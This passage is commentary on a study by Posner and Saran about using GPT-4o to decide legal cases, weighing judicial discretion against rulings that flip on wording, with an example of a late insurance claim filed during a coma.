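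Posner and Saran also give the opposite reading. Legislators can't foresee every case, and judges who bend a rule to avoid an absurd result help maintain public confidence in the law. The bail question reduced to predicting one number, but few legal questions do. They add that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students did, so anyone who thinks it outperformed the judges must also think students would make better judges. That last argument is weak, because students could be better than judges at ignoring a defendant's charm but worse at most of the rest of the job.

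They conclude that AI could decide low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically and the public accepts AI rulings, with human judges reviewing the results. Wording should also matter least in these disputes, because the margins are usually wide.

The case for discretion does not justify rulings that flip because of wording. Suppose a policy requires claims within 30 days, and a woman files on day 40 because she was in a coma. A formalist would reject the claim and a more flexible judge might allow it, but both would be responding to the coma. Neither would defend a system that allowed the claim if her letter used the word "unconscious" and rejected it if she wrote "in a coma". But a system trained to ignore the choice between those words might also learn to ignore why she was late.
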